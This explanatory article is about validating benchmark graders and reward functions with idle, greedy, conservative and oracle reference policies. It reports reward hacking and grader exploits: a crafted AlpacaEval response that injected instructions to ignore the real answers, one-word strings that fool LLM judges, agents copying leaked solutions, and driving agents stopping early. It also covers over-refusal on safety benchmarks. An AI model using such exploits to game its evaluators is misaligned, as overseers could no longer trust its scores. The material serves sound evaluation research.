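Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026), in *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, tested tau-bench's grader again without running any model. They replayed recorded runs through the official reward function and altered them one at a time. A successful run scored 1, but the same run scored 0 after they corrupted one of its changes to the database. A run with a wrong answer also scored 0. In these tests, the score depended on what the agent achieved. Yet an empty run still passed 5 of the 115 retail tasks, because those tasks required no change to the database and no particular reply.

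Their own benchmark, ComtradeBench, did worse. In it, an agent must download trade records from an unreliable data service, remove duplicates and submit the result with a short description and a log. The original grader gave 0.648 out of 1 to an empty file with a tidy description and log, and 0.987 to both the correct records and a set of invented ones. The "correctness" part of the grade compared the number of rows in the file with the number the submission declared, so a file could match its declared count and contain none of the right records. When a grader gives marks for form, the empty submission used to test it should be well formed, because an idle policy that submitted no description or log might have scored much lower here and left the fault hidden.

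*Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (Shao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in WildClawBench, a benchmark of long everyday tasks, in which an agent earned full marks without doing the task or deceiving the grader. The agent was supposed to summarize a book chapter, but it opened the file and stopped without writing anything. The benchmark's own validity check marked the submission invalid, but the grader ignored that result and gave it a score of 1. When the researchers applied the check before grading, the score fell to 0. They had picked out the WildClawBench runs because they looked suspicious, so the case does not show how common the fault is.

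### The empty run as a routine control

Makers of tasks for coding agents can catch many of these faults automatically. Each task in Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, comes with tests and a reference solution. Abundant AI's *Task Criteria*, a guide to writing tasks in this style, requires a "NOP" (no operation) check, which sets up the task, changes nothing and runs the tests. The tests should fail, because passing them should require a change that only the solution makes.

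If the tests pass before an agent has done anything, the task would reward it for doing nothing. Abundant AI gives two usual causes: the script doesn't call the tests, or the tests don't fail when they should. Both mistakes are easy to make and hard to notice, since a good solution passes too.

A broken task can pass the NOP check, because tests also fail when a software package is missing. Only the matching run with the reference solution would reveal this problem. Partial credit also needs care. Suppose a project already has nine working tests and the task adds a tenth. An empty run fails if the agent must pass all ten, but earns 0.9 if the reward is the share of tests passed. The designer should therefore check the reward for the empty run as well as whether the tests failed.

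The impossible requests in tau-bench would reward an idle agent, since the correct database is the unchanged one. The grader could prevent this by also requiring the agent to record a refusal.

### An idle policy against a learned reward

Some reward functions are learned from data rather than written by a designer, and nobody can find their faults by reading them. In *Deep Bayesian Reward Learning from Preferences* (2019), Brown and Niekum learned rewards for five Atari games from 12 ranked recordings of mediocre play in each game. Their method draws 100,000 plausible reward functions, favouring those that agree with the ranking, and estimates what a policy would earn under each.

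In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks, better policies also played for longer. A reward that gave a small amount for every time step would therefore rank these policies correctly, but it would also favour a policy that lasted a long time and achieved nothing. To test this, they ran a policy that never released the ball. The game could not end, so it ran until the emulator timed out after 99,994 steps.

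| Policy in Breakout | Average steps | Mean learned return | 5th percentile of learned return | Average game score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barely trained | 214 | 0.8 | −1.7 | 2.2 |
| Partly trained | 1,071 | 21.5 | 11.6 | 43.8 |
| Trained on the most probable learned reward | 29,761 | 2,030.4 | 75.7 | 419.7 |
| Idle | 99,994 | 6,256.2 | −134.9 | 0 |

The policy that never started playing had a mean learned return three times that of the best player. It earned slightly less per step, about 0.063 compared with about 0.068, but its return was higher because it lasted more than three times as long.

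The fifth percentile gives a different ranking. Under the least favourable 5% of the plausible rewards, the idle policy earned −134.9 or less, which put it below even the barely trained policy. Its return varied across the plausible rewards, but the average didn't show this. Brown and Niekum suggest that such a worst-case figure might help detect reward hacking, in which a policy scores well without doing what the designer wanted. They also found that their learned rewards ranked policies less accurately in some of the other games, so the figure doesn't replace running the idle policy.

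### Constant answers and model judges

When a language model grades the answers, the useless policy can be one that gives the same reply to every prompt. Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024) called this a null model in *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* and entered several in AlpacaEval 2.0. For each of the benchmark's 805 instructions, GPT-4 picks the better of the entrant's answer and another model's. The simple null models did badly, as they should. One that always replied "Pick me!" won less than 1% of the comparisons, as did others that praised their own quality.

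A carefully built constant response did far better than "Pick me!", so a designer who had tried only "Pick me!" would have concluded that the judge was sound. The response imitated the layout of the grading prompt and contained an instruction to ignore the real answers, a fake instruction to output nothing, and two empty answers. It won 76.8% of comparisons after the benchmark's length correction. Zheng and colleagues raised this to 86.5% by adding a prefix they found by automated search. They ran the search on other instructions, so the attack didn't depend on seeing the benchmark's own. The best verified real model won 57.5%.

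The crafted string was an attack that a learner would be unlikely to stumble on. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe strings that a model found during training. They were training it to answer questions, and a second model acted as the judge. The judge saw the question, the correct answer and the response, and gave a reward of 1 if the response matched the answer and 0 if not. Partway through, the training collapsed. The responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens and consisted of openers such as "Solution" or "Thought process:" with nothing after them, but the judge kept accepting them.

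The researchers then tried ten such strings on a range of judges and five sets of questions. The table shows how often some of the judges accepted an empty response as correct on one set covering many subjects.

| Judge | A blank space | A comma | "Thought process:" | "Let's solve this problem step by step." | Average of all ten strings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 76.8% | 79.7% | 73.0% | 59.8% | 66.2% |
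| Qwen2.5 72B | 49.7% | 34.8% | 67.0% | 70.5% | 51.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 9.8% | 7.5% | 11.7% | 15.4% | 9.0% |
| GPT-4o | 9.4% | 0.3% | 28.9% | 23.8% | 10.4% |
| General-Verifier | 26.7% | 0.1% | 17.3% | 0.1% | 4.6% |
| Claude 4 | 0% | 0% | 0.5% | 4.1% | 0.7% |

Qwen2.5 72B, the judge in the collapsed run, accepted the "step by step" opener 70.5% of the time, which helps to explain the collapse. If it had otherwise accepted only correct answers, a model that answered fewer than 70.5% of the questions correctly would have earned more by writing only the opener.

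The table also shows why testing one constant answer is not enough. General-Verifier, a model trained to check answers, almost never accepted a comma but accepted a blank space more than a quarter of the time, and 66.8% of the time on one set of mathematics problems. A designer also cannot assume that a larger judge is safer, since the 72-billion-parameter Qwen model did much worse than the 7-billion-parameter one.

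These judges are now old, but the test takes almost no effort to repeat on a new one. *AdvJudge-Zero* (2025) describes an automatic search that finds more such short strings, including some that fool open-weight judges more often than the original ten. The fault is fairly easy to reduce. Zhao and colleagues took 20,000 model-written solutions, kept only the first sentence of each, labelled them as wrong and added them to the 160,000 examples on which they trained a judge. The resulting judges accepted almost none of the ten strings, even though the new examples contained none of them.

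### Deciding whether a high floor is a fault

Designers can sometimes calculate what a useless policy should score. A motionless paddle in Catch should succeed one time in five, and a random guesser should get a quarter of four-option questions right. If the measured score matches the calculation, it comes from the task itself. If it is higher, the designer should look at the episodes in which the useless policy succeeded and describe what happened in them without mentioning the score.

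In some tau-bench tasks, a customer asks for something the airline doesn't allow. The do-nothing agent never replies, which is bad service, but it passes because the database is still correct. The floor is therefore a fault in the reward, which checks only part of what the agent should do. The grader also needs to check that the agent refused the request. The tasks themselves are worth keeping because they test restraint. The GPT-4o agent passed fewer airline tasks than the do-nothing agent did, so it must have failed some that required no action, most likely by changing a booking it should have left alone.

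Inaction can also be a strong policy under a reward that works as intended. Suppose the long road closes and the crash penalty stays at 100. The courier can now take the short road, which earns −13.8 on average, or stay parked and earn 0. Parking is the best policy for a courier that doesn't know about the ice. To check that the reward isn't biased towards parking, the designer can test a case where driving should win, such as a day without ice, when the short road earns 8 and parking still earns 0. A courier that knew about the ice each morning could drive only on clear days and earn 6.4 on average. The reward is sound, and an agent that earns −2 has learned a worse policy than parking.

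Bellemare and colleagues found that doing nothing scored best in some Atari games, including Tennis. The problem in Tennis was that the learning agents of the time weren't very good, not that the game's score was flawed, since a player who won more points than it lost would finish above zero. Anyone reporting those agents' scores needed to mention that an idle player did better.

A constant policy can also score well because the decision doesn't matter. In one version of ComtradeBench, the model's only choice was whether to retry or skip a page that had failed to load. Retries were free, and the three models never skipped in 120 episodes. A one-line rule that always retries would have done the same. The task could not distinguish a good decision-maker from a bad one, even though there was nothing wrong with the reward. Zhang and colleagues recommend running fixed rules such as "always retry"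 and "always skip" before the experiment to detect this problem.

Whether or not the floor reflects a fault in the reward function, the designer should report the tasks that an idle policy passes separately from the rest, because subtracting the floor from an agent's score doesn't show how many of the other tasks the agent solved. Suppose the do-nothing agent passes 38 tasks out of 100 and another agent passes 50. If the second agent passed all of those 38, it solved only 12 of the other 62, or 19%. If it failed all 38, it solved 50 of the 62, or 81%. Subtracting the floor gives 12 in both cases.

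## Greedy and conservative policies: haste and inaction

An agent can fail by rushing and causing damage, or by being so cautious that it gets little done. The greedy and conservative policies are simple examples of these two failures, and the behaviour a designer wants usually lies between them. Running both shows whether a reward function puts too much weight on speed, which raises the greedy policy's score, or on safety, which raises the conservative policy's.

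Under the courier's first reward, for instance, greedy earns 5.2 and conservative earns 4. The crash penalty is one possible cause, but the price of time is another. If each minute of driving costs m points instead of 1, the two returns are

greedy: 7 − 1.8m

conservative: 10 − 6m

The greedy and conservative couriers score the same when m is about 0.71 points per minute. If m is lowered to 0.5 and the crash penalty stays at 5, the conservative courier scores 7 and the greedy one 6.1. Comparing the two shows that the original reward favours haste, but the designer still has to decide which number to change.

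### Writing the two policies

Unlike an idle policy, a conservative policy usually still attempts the task, but with wide safety margins. In some tasks, such as answering questions, the most cautious option is to decline, so the two policies behave the same way.

| Task | Greedy policy | Conservative policy |
|---|---|---|
| Control, such as driving | Heads for the goal at full speed and brakes only when something is in the way | Drives slowly, leaves long gaps and stops when the road ahead is unclear |
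| Scheduling jobs on shared machines | Starts the next job at once on the fastest free machine | Keeps a machine in reserve and starts a job only if it is sure to finish on time |
| Answering questions with a language model | Submits its first answer to every question | Declines every question, or all but the easiest |
| Using tools with a language model | Acts on the first plausible reading of a request | Asks for confirmation before every change |

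The greedy script should follow a fixed rule about the task, such as "always take the short road". A script that tries each action in a copy of the simulator and picks the one with the highest immediate reward is also greedy, but its behaviour changes whenever the designer edits the reward, so nobody knows beforehand how good that behaviour will be.

It also helps to write several policies with different levels of caution, such as the same driving script with speed limits of 20, 40 and 60 km/h. The policy with the highest return shows how much caution the reward favours, which the two extremes alone can't show.

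### Comparing them with better policies

If the greedy policy scores almost as well as the oracle-like one, the task may need little foresight. Suppose the short road is icy on only 1% of days. The greedy courier then earns 7.86 and the oracle-like courier 7.96, so a learner would gain almost nothing by checking for ice. The designer should also compare outcomes, because a faulty reward can make the scores close too. With ice on 20% of days and a penalty of 3 points per minute, both couriers earn 1.6, although the greedy one crashes on one day in five.

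If the greedy policy scores higher than the oracle-like one, either the reward or the oracle is wrong. With a time penalty of 4 points per minute, the greedy courier averages −0.2 and the oracle-like courier −1.2. The reward is at fault here, because on an icy morning taking the long road scores 10 − 24 = −14, while crashing after one minute scores −4 − 5 = −9, so crashing scores better than delivering. Now suppose the penalty is back at 1 point per minute, but the oracle-like script reads the ice signal backwards and takes the short road only when it is icy. It averages 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × (−6) = 2, well below the greedy courier's 5.2. The designer can tell the two cases apart by looking at the icy days, when a working oracle delivers its parcel and the broken one crashes.

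A conservative policy that outscores every competent policy suggests that the reward function favors caution too much. Suppose the designer, worried about ice, subtracts 5 points for every trip on the short road. The oracle-like courier's score drops to 3.2, below the conservative courier's 4, because it now loses points for taking the short road even on days when that road is safe.

Raising the crash penalty could not produce that result, because the oracle-like courier doesn't crash. To detect an excessive crash penalty, the designer needs a competent policy that sometimes makes mistakes. For example, a courier whose forecast misses one icy day in ten crashes on 2% of days and earns 7.1 − 0.02c, where c is the crash penalty. It beats the conservative courier until c reaches 155. A higher penalty rewards caution too much if the designer would accept a crash on 2% of days, a judgement that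 indifference points make explicit.

### Guessing and abstaining

In question answering, the greedy policy always guesses and the conservative policy always replies "I don't know". Most tests give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else. A guess that is right with probability p then has an expected score of p, and abstaining scores 0, so guessing scores higher on average whenever p is above 0.

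In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue that this kind of marking helps explain why language models confidently state falsehoods. Developers tune and select models by their test scores, and a model that guesses when unsure scores higher than an otherwise identical model that abstains. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined marked answers only as right or wrong and gave no credit for abstaining. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) reports the same gap in four other widely used benchmarks.

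Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above a threshold t, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. An answer then earns, on average,

p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t)

Abstaining still earns 0. Multiplying the expression by 1 − t gives p(1 − t) − (1 − p)t, which simplifies to p − t. Answering therefore earns more on average than abstaining only when p is greater than t.

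For t = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. A model that is 80% sure gains 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 by answering, and one that is 70% sure loses 0.2. The 2025 paper misprints this penalty as 2, which would have made guessing worthwhile at any confidence above two thirds. A policy that was right 70% of the time would have scored above zero with that penalty, so anyone who ran one would have caught the error.

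Suppose a model can reliably answer 60 of the 100 questions on a test, and a guess on any of the others has a 25% chance of being correct. The table compares three policies it could follow over the whole test.

| Policy | Right or wrong only | Penalty of 1 (t = 0.5) | Penalty of 3 (t = 0.75) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always guess | 70 | 40 | −20 |
| Answer only the known questions | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Always abstain | 0 | 0 | 0 |

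Right-or-wrong marking ranks the guesser first. Both penalties rank the selective policy first, but they rank the other two differently because the guesser's 70% accuracy is above one penalty's threshold of 0.5 and below the other's threshold of 0.75. Before choosing the penalty, a designer has to decide whether a source that is right 70% of the time is better than none.

The same inversion appears with real models. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) tested four leading models of late 2025 on 4,326 factual questions, along with a more careful version of each that answered every question twice and abstained if the two answers disagreed. For GPT-5, wrong answers fell from about 44% of the questions to about 14%, while right answers fell from 49% to 42%. The careful version therefore ranked lower on accuracy, as it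 did for all four models. With a penalty of 1 for each error, GPT-5's careful version scored 0.28 and the original scored 0.05.

At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models in their ordinary form scored below zero, so a policy of always abstaining would have beaten them. The researchers attribute this to overconfidence, and the reward itself was sound. The prompt had stated the rule, and under that rule a model that judges its own confidence correctly answers only when it expects to gain by answering, so its expected score can't be negative.

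A public benchmark now scores abstention this way. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, put 6,000 difficult factual questions to 36 models, with instructions to answer only when confident. The main score is

100 × (correct − incorrect) / all questions

This amounts to a penalty of 1 and a threshold of 0.5. GPT-5 on its high setting answered 39% of the questions correctly, which tied for the highest accuracy. But it gave wrong answers to 81% of the rest, or about 49% of all questions, so it scored about −10. Claude 4.1 Opus was less accurate, at 36%, but had the top score, 4.8. Only three models scored above zero, and Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that a model that abstained from every question would have come fourth.

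That high rank reflected the models of the time, since a model that never answers scores 0 regardless of how other models do. In December 2026, the leading score on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a revised version of the test, was 67, so a silent model would now be far from the top. Because a conservative policy's rank among trained models can change a great deal under the same scoring rule, it is better to compare the policy with others of known quality.

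The benchmark also reports a hallucination rate, which is the share of wrong answers among all responses that were not correct. A model that never answers scores 0%. MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the best hallucination rate, 1%, on an earlier 2026 version of the leaderboard, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*. The rate is useful for describing a model, but using it as a reward would encourage the model not to answer.

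The size of the reward for abstaining matters in training as well as in testing. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) describes training runs in which this reward directly controlled the trade-off between accuracy and wrong answers. Moderate rewards reduced wrong answers without severely hurting performance, particularly in larger models.

### Refusing every request

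Safety tests can reward caution too much in a more direct way. *UniSAFE* (2026), a safety benchmark for models that handle both text and images, defines a non-harmful rate as the share of prompts that a model either refuses or answers with output in the lowest risk category. A model that refused everything would score 100%. GPT-5 had a higher rate than Gemini 2.5 on every type of task, but most of GPT-5's non-harmful results were refusals. Readers can see this because *UniSAFE* also reports refusals and safe outputs separately, not just the combined rate.

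All the prompts in that measure are unsafe, so a refusal is never the wrong response. *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026), a study of when models should decline to answer, has a similar test of 100 questions, all of which lack the evidence needed for an answer. The paper states that the score on this test equals the abstention rate. A second test in the study included answerable questions, and GPT-4o wrongly declined 10% of them.

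The remedy is to include harmless requests that look risky and count how many the model answers. *SSP-Bench* (2026) found that models that refused more harmful prompts also tended to refuse more harmless ones, with a rank correlation of 0.836 (1 would mean identical rankings). The Qwen 3.5 models scored 98–99% on safety but answered only 78–84% of the harmless prompts.

A policy that refuses everything scores 100% on safety and 0% on harmless requests, and one that answers everything scores the reverse if it gives a harmful answer to every harmful prompt. Averaging the two scores would give each policy 50%, while multiplying them would give each 0%. Multiplying seems better, though it can still reward a policy between these extremes too much.

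### Stopping early in a driving test

The public leaderboard for the CARLA driving simulator multiplied two measures in this way, with an agent's driving score being the percentage of the route it completed times an infraction penalty. According to CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.0*, the penalty started at 1 and each infraction multiplied it by a fixed factor, such as 0.5 for hitting a pedestrian or 0.6 for hitting another vehicle. A parked car correctly scored 0 because it had completed none of the route.

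But a car that drove a short way and then stopped could beat one that kept going. Zimmerlin, Beißwenger and colleagues (2024), in *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Datasets*, explain why. Route completion grows in proportion to distance, while the penalty shrinks exponentially. If infractions occur at a steady rate, the expected score after a fraction x of a route of L kilometres is roughly

100 · x · I^(xL)

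where I is the factor by which an average kilometre of driving multiplies the penalty. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best place to stop:

x = −1 / (L · ln I)

The researchers estimated I at 0.43 for their own agent and L at about 10.3 km. That makes x about 0.115, so the agent should stop after 1.18 km. By the same formula, it would score about 4.2 by stopping there and less than 0.02 by finishing the route. On a route of this length, stopping early gives a higher score to any agent with I below 0.907, meaning one that loses more than about 9% of its score per kilometre.

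They tried it by setting the agent's target speed to zero after 1.5 km. The table shows the average results, first for an agent trained on the test town and then for one that was not.

| Agent | Stops early? | Route completed | Infraction penalty | Driving score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on all towns | No | 68.53% | 0.04 | 0.96 |
| Trained on all towns | Yes | 11.47% | 0.43 | 5.10 |
| Test town withheld | No | 50.20% | 0.10 | 1.08 |
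| Test town withheld | Yes | 10.91% | 0.34 | 3.73 |

Stopping multiplied the first agent's score by more than five, although its driving hadn't improved. None of the leading entries that the researchers list from the official test completed more than 18.1% of the route on average. The researchers infer that all these entries stopped early, whether on purpose or not, though weak drivers may also have got stuck.

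The usual reference policies would have missed this fault. A rule-based expert with access to the simulator's internal data scored 40.20 and a parked car would have scored 0, so comparing them would have shown the expected ranking. The inversion appeared only when someone compared the same agent with and without an early stop. A designer can repeat that comparison in any long task by stopping a policy at several points and checking whether the score ever falls as the policy completes more of the task.

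The organizers saw the problem too. CARLA announced that participants had begun looking for the best moment to stop instead of trying to finish, which "go[es] against the spirit of the leaderboard", and changed the penalty in March 2025. CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1* gives the new formula:

penalty = 1 / (1 + sum of the infraction coefficients)

The coefficient is 1.0 for each collision with a pedestrian and 0.7 for each collision with a vehicle. Under the old rule, an agent that hit one vehicle per kilometre on a 10 km route scored about 7.0 if it stopped after 1.5 km and 0.6 if it finished. Under the new rule, the same agent scores 7.3 if it stops there and 12.5 if it finishes. At any steady rate of infractions, the expected score now rises with distance, though more and more slowly.

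Stopping can still earn a higher score when the danger ahead is unusually high. A car that has driven 9 km of the 10 without an infraction scores 90 if it stops, but 50 if it goes on and hits a pedestrian in the last kilometre. Few people would want to remove that incentive, since a driver should stop if the only alternative is to hit someone. The old rule was flawed because it made stopping the best choice for almost any imperfect driver, anywhere on the route.

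Zimmerlin and colleagues had proposed a different fix, multiplying route completion by the penalty for an average kilometre instead of the penalty for the whole trip. If an agent's infraction rate is steady, its score then rises linearly with distance, so it always scores highest by finishing the route.

### A small scheduling example

*GPU Scheduler OpenEnv*, a 2026 write-up of a hobby project, includes a table of simple policies that anyone can check in the same way. The task is to assign six to ten computing jobs to graphics processors that differ in memory, speed and cost. The reward adds points for each completed job, with a bonus for priority, and deducts points for missed deadlines, impossible assignments, idle processors and unnecessary expense.

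The write-up compares three hand-written rules. First-come-first-served takes jobs in order of arrival, earliest-deadline-first takes the most urgent one, and best-fit chooses the processor whose memory matches the job most closely. All three are greedy, since none plans beyond the next assignment. These are the results for the scenario called "cost pressure", together with those of a language model and a small learned policy:

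| Policy | Total reward | Jobs completed | Jobs missed | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 51.5 | 7 | 0 | 29.0 |
| First-come-first-served | 51.0 | 7 | 0 | 29.0 |
| Learned policy | 46.3 | 7 | 0 | 32.2 |
| Earliest-deadline-first | 44.7 | 7 | 0 | 30.8 |
| Best-fit | 34.6 | 6 | 1 | 24.4 |

Best-fit spends the least but ranks last in a scenario meant to test control of spending. It saves 4.6 units of cost compared with first-come-first-served but scores 16.4 points lower, mainly because it misses a job. The author may have intended this, since a scheduler that saves money by dropping work isn't much use. But if the missed job was trivial or the budget was tight, the order is wrong. The write-up gives no expected order for the policies, so a reader can't tell whether this ranking is the intended one. The author could settle this by stating how much money one missed job is worth.

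Cost doesn't explain the rest of the ranking either. The learned policy spends more than earliest-deadline-first but earns a higher reward, although both complete all seven jobs. The penalty for idle processors may explain this, since the learned policy uses more of their capacity. Printing each part of the reward separately would show whether it does.

The author designed the four scenarios so that no single greedy rule would win them all, and none did. Earliest-deadline-first wins the scenario with tight deadlines, earning 48.8 against 29.8 for first-come-first-served. Best-fit wins the one that rewards waiting for a cheaper processor. In the fourth scenario, best-fit and first-come-first-served tie at 37.5.

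The table has no conservative policy, such as one that holds a processor in reserve or waits until a cheap one is available, so it can't show whether the reward function rewards caution too much. It also has no random or oracle-like policy, so nobody can tell how much room a learner has to improve. The best score under cost pressure, 51.5, might be close to the maximum or far below it, and a random scheduler might score 10 or 45.

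## Oracle-like policies: whether good behaviour earns top marks

An oracle-like policy is one the designer expects to score highest, which the scheduling comparison lacked. If it scores badly, the reward function fails to reward good behaviour, and training will push a learner towards something else. A policy that outscores the oracle also needs an explanation, because it either does the task better or exploits a fault in the reward function.

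### Four kinds of oracle

People call several different things an oracle, and a high score means something different for each.

A stored reference solution is a script or answer that a task's author writes along with the task. If it passes, the verifier accepts at least one solution, but a learner may still be unable to find that solution. For example, a script that writes "42" into the answer file can pass even if nobody could work out 42 from the instructions and files provided.

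A scripted expert follows rules and reacts to what happens, like the Catch paddle that moves towards the ball. The designer can run it on thousands of different episodes, whereas a stored solution usually fits only one. If the script uses only the information the learner will have, a learner could match its average return. Many scripts use more information than that. The rule-based driver that scored 40.20 in CARLA read the simulator's internal data, so its score doesn't show that a car with only cameras could do as well.

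A skilled human who has read only the instructions can test whether they mention everything the verifier checks, which the task's author can't do. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, an engineering guide, recommends tasks on which two experts would independently reach the same verdict, and suggests checking whether those experts could pass the task themselves. A person's score is not a maximum, because a program may be faster or more exact.

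A policy such as the oracle-like courier has hidden or future information that no learner can have when choosing an action. If the policy uses this information as well as possible, its expected return is an upper bound for every policy. The bound doesn't show how close a policy without the information could come to it.

### The bound from perfect information

With a crash penalty of 100, the oracle-like courier earns 7.2 a day on average and the conservative courier earns 4. A courier that can't see the ice can't do better than 4, because it can only choose one of the three options or mix them, and the best option, the long road, earns 4. The difference of 3.2 therefore doesn't measure how much such a courier could improve. A learner could earn part of it only if the designer gave it some clue about the ice, such as the morning temperature.

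The same comparison is useful in problems that are too large to solve exactly. As *Lookahead-Bounded Q-Learning* (2020) explains, any policy that obeys the rules gives a lower bound on the best achievable return, but an upper bound is harder to find. *Monte Carlo Tree Search with Sampled Information Relaxation Dual Bounds* (2017) describes one method, which lets the policy see the future. The designer draws one possible future, including the outcome of every chance event, and finds the best actions for it, then repeats this for many futures. The average of the best returns estimates an upper bound on what any policy that cannot see the future can achieve.

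The calculation requires the best actions for each future, and a hand-written oracle may not take them. When the reward function deducted 4 points per minute of driving, the oracle-like courier averaged −1.2, because its slow deliveries on icy days lost more points than they gained. A courier that knew about the ice and chose the highest return would take the short road on clear days for 2 points and stay parked on icy ones, for an average of 1.6. The upper bound is therefore 1.6, and a learner that scored between −1.2 and 1.6 would be no cause for alarm.

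A perfect-information bound can also be too high to be useful. Balseiro and Brown (2019) point out in *Approximations to stochastic dynamic programs via information relaxation duality* that perfect information is quite valuable in many problems, as it is to the courier. In *Information relaxations and duality in stochastic dynamic programs*, Brown, Smith and Sun (2010) address this by letting the policy see the future but penalising it for using what it sees. The penalty must average zero for a policy that can't see the future, so that the result remains a valid upper bound.

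For the courier, the charge could be 4 points for taking the short road on a clear day, with 16 points added for taking it on an icy one. A courier that takes the short road without seeing the ice loses 0.8 × 4 = 3.2 points a day on average and gains 0.2 × 16 = 3.2, for no net change. The oracle-like courier takes the short road only when it is clear, so it loses the 4 points each time and never gains the 16. It now earns 8 − 4 = 4 on clear days and 4 on icy days, when the short road would still earn only −101 + 16 = −85. The upper bound falls from 7.2 to 4, which is what the conservative courier earns. This proves that no courier without knowledge of the ice can do better than the conservative one.

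A poorly chosen charge still gives a valid bound, but a looser one. If the designer halves both amounts, the bound is 0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 4 = 5.6. *Information Relaxation and A Duality-Driven Algorithm for Stochastic Dynamic Programs* (2020) notes that the right charge makes the bound exact, and that the bound then helps to assess a particular policy. The ideal charge depends on values the designer knows only after solving the problem, so people approximate it in practice. Brown, Smith and Sun still obtained tight bounds with relatively little extra computation for two hard problems: managing an inventory when demand is unknown and changing, and valuing financial options.

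If a scripted policy scores close to the bound, a learner has little room to improve on it. If it scores far below the bound, the designer can't tell whether a learner could do better or the bound is loose.

### Reference solutions as a routine control

In tasks for coding agents, the oracle is usually a stored solution, and running it takes one command. Harbor's *Task Structure*, documentation for the software that runs Terminal-Bench tasks, describes an "Oracle agent" that copies the solution into the task's container (an isolated software environment) and runs it in place of a model. The tests then run and write the reward to a file. Ordinary runs don't copy the solution in, so the agent can't read it. Task authors may leave the solution out, but then nobody can check the task this way.

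The control also tests the machine that runs the task. According to Harbor's *Running Terminal-Bench*, users who can run the oracle solutions have installed the software correctly.

The largest published record of such controls comes from the making of Terminal-Bench 3. *What Makes a Terminal-Bench Task Hard?* (Lue Chee Lip, Moraski and colleagues, 2026) examines 639 scored tasks and 28,801 runs. Of these runs, 1,605 used the reference solution and 1,309 submitted nothing. In another 4,668, an agent was told to pass any way it could, including by cheating.

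No ordinary agent honestly passed 125 of the tasks. A leaderboard would show 0% for every one of them, but the researchers found several reasons for the zeros. They sorted the tasks by the first finding that applied:

| Finding | Tasks |
|---|---|
| The reference solution failed | 14 |
| Infrastructure faults caused at least half of the agents' failures | 8 |
| An agent could pass only by getting around the verifier | 4 |
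| The reference solution passed every recorded run | 78 |
| Too little evidence that anyone could solve the task | 21 |

Zeros can have very different causes, as two of the tasks show. Agents failed all 33 trials of iron-codex, but the reference solution passed, so the task may well be hard. In pipeline-tied-weights, all 18 ordinary attempts ended in an infrastructure failure before the agent had done any real work.

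For 53 of the 78 tasks, the record holds only one run of the reference solution, and a single pass can be luck if the solution depends on a download or finishes close to the time limit. This happens often enough that the version-numbering rules of Terminal-Bench 4.0 cover fixes to "oracle flakiness".

Lue Chee Lip and colleagues stress that even repeated passes show only that the verifier accepts the author's own solution. They don't show that the verifier is complete, meaning that it accepts every valid solution. Agents often work quite differently from the author. In *TerminalWorld* (2026), a benchmark built from recordings of people at the command line, the median overlap between the agents' commands and the person's was 21.4%. Terminal-Bench's *What Makes a Good Terminal Bench Task* advises authors to test outcomes instead of implementation details, so that other correct solutions can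 pass.

A designer can try more routes by varying the oracle. *ARE* (2025), which presents a platform for agent environments, describes such tests. The developers made some changes to the oracle's actions that should affect success and some that should not, and checked that the verifier's verdict changed only when it should. Since the altered scripts might not resemble real agents' behaviour, the developers also compared the verifier with human verdicts on 450 runs. It accepted 95% of the successful runs. A simpler verifier, just a language model given a list of the agent's actions and the criteria, accepted 83%.

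### Hard tasks that turn out to be broken

A reference solution matters most for a task that no agent has solved, because no other run shows that the task works. Anthropic warns that when a leading model fails all of 100 attempts, the cause is usually a broken task rather than an incapable agent.

Terminal-Bench's *Harbor-Index* (2026), a collection of 82 difficult tasks from existing benchmarks, gives an idea of how common this is. Its makers started with 6,627 candidates and kept the 1,311 that leading agents solved in at most 6 of 18 attempts. A language model then audited each task, with access to the instructions, tests, reference solution and agents' runs, and 307 passed. Fourteen human reviewers examined those and rejected roughly a third of the hardest candidates as broken. Selecting tasks by low pass rate alone would have kept these broken tasks in the benchmark.

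The makers also found that FeatureBench, one of the source benchmarks, included a clean copy of the reference code in the agent's container. Stronger models copied it to pass without writing the feature.

### When the oracle scores badly

If the oracle fails, the designer should first find out whether the verifier tested its solution at all. Abundant AI separates two common causes of failure, a broken setup (such as a missing package) and a wrong solution, which is harder to fix. Comparing the oracle's error messages with those of the empty run helps to tell them apart. If both runs stop at the same missing package, the tests never reached the solution.

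Every policy fails a task whose environment is broken. Gaia2 is a benchmark in which events are supposed to happen while the agent works, but *Harbor-Index* reports that in some tasks they never happened and every run timed out. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes a task that asked for the battery percentage of a virtual machine that had no battery.

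A stale solution worked when its author wrote it but fails now because something has changed. Terminal-Bench (2026) identified nine tasks in version 2.0 that relied on outside software or data that had changed after release. A designer who has kept a copy of the original environment can confirm the diagnosis by running the solution there. The stored answer can also go stale, which makes the verifier reject correct work.

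To test for a time limit that is too short, the designer can remove the limit and run the oracle again. Terminal-Bench found eight tasks whose time or computing budget was too small for the reference solution or another valid approach to finish consistently. Suppose the courier's day ended after 5 minutes. The long road takes 6, so the conservative courier would earn −5 every day, and the oracle-like courier's average would drop from 7.2 to 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × (−5) = 5.4. The reward function would be the same, but the best choice on an icy morning would now be to stay parked.

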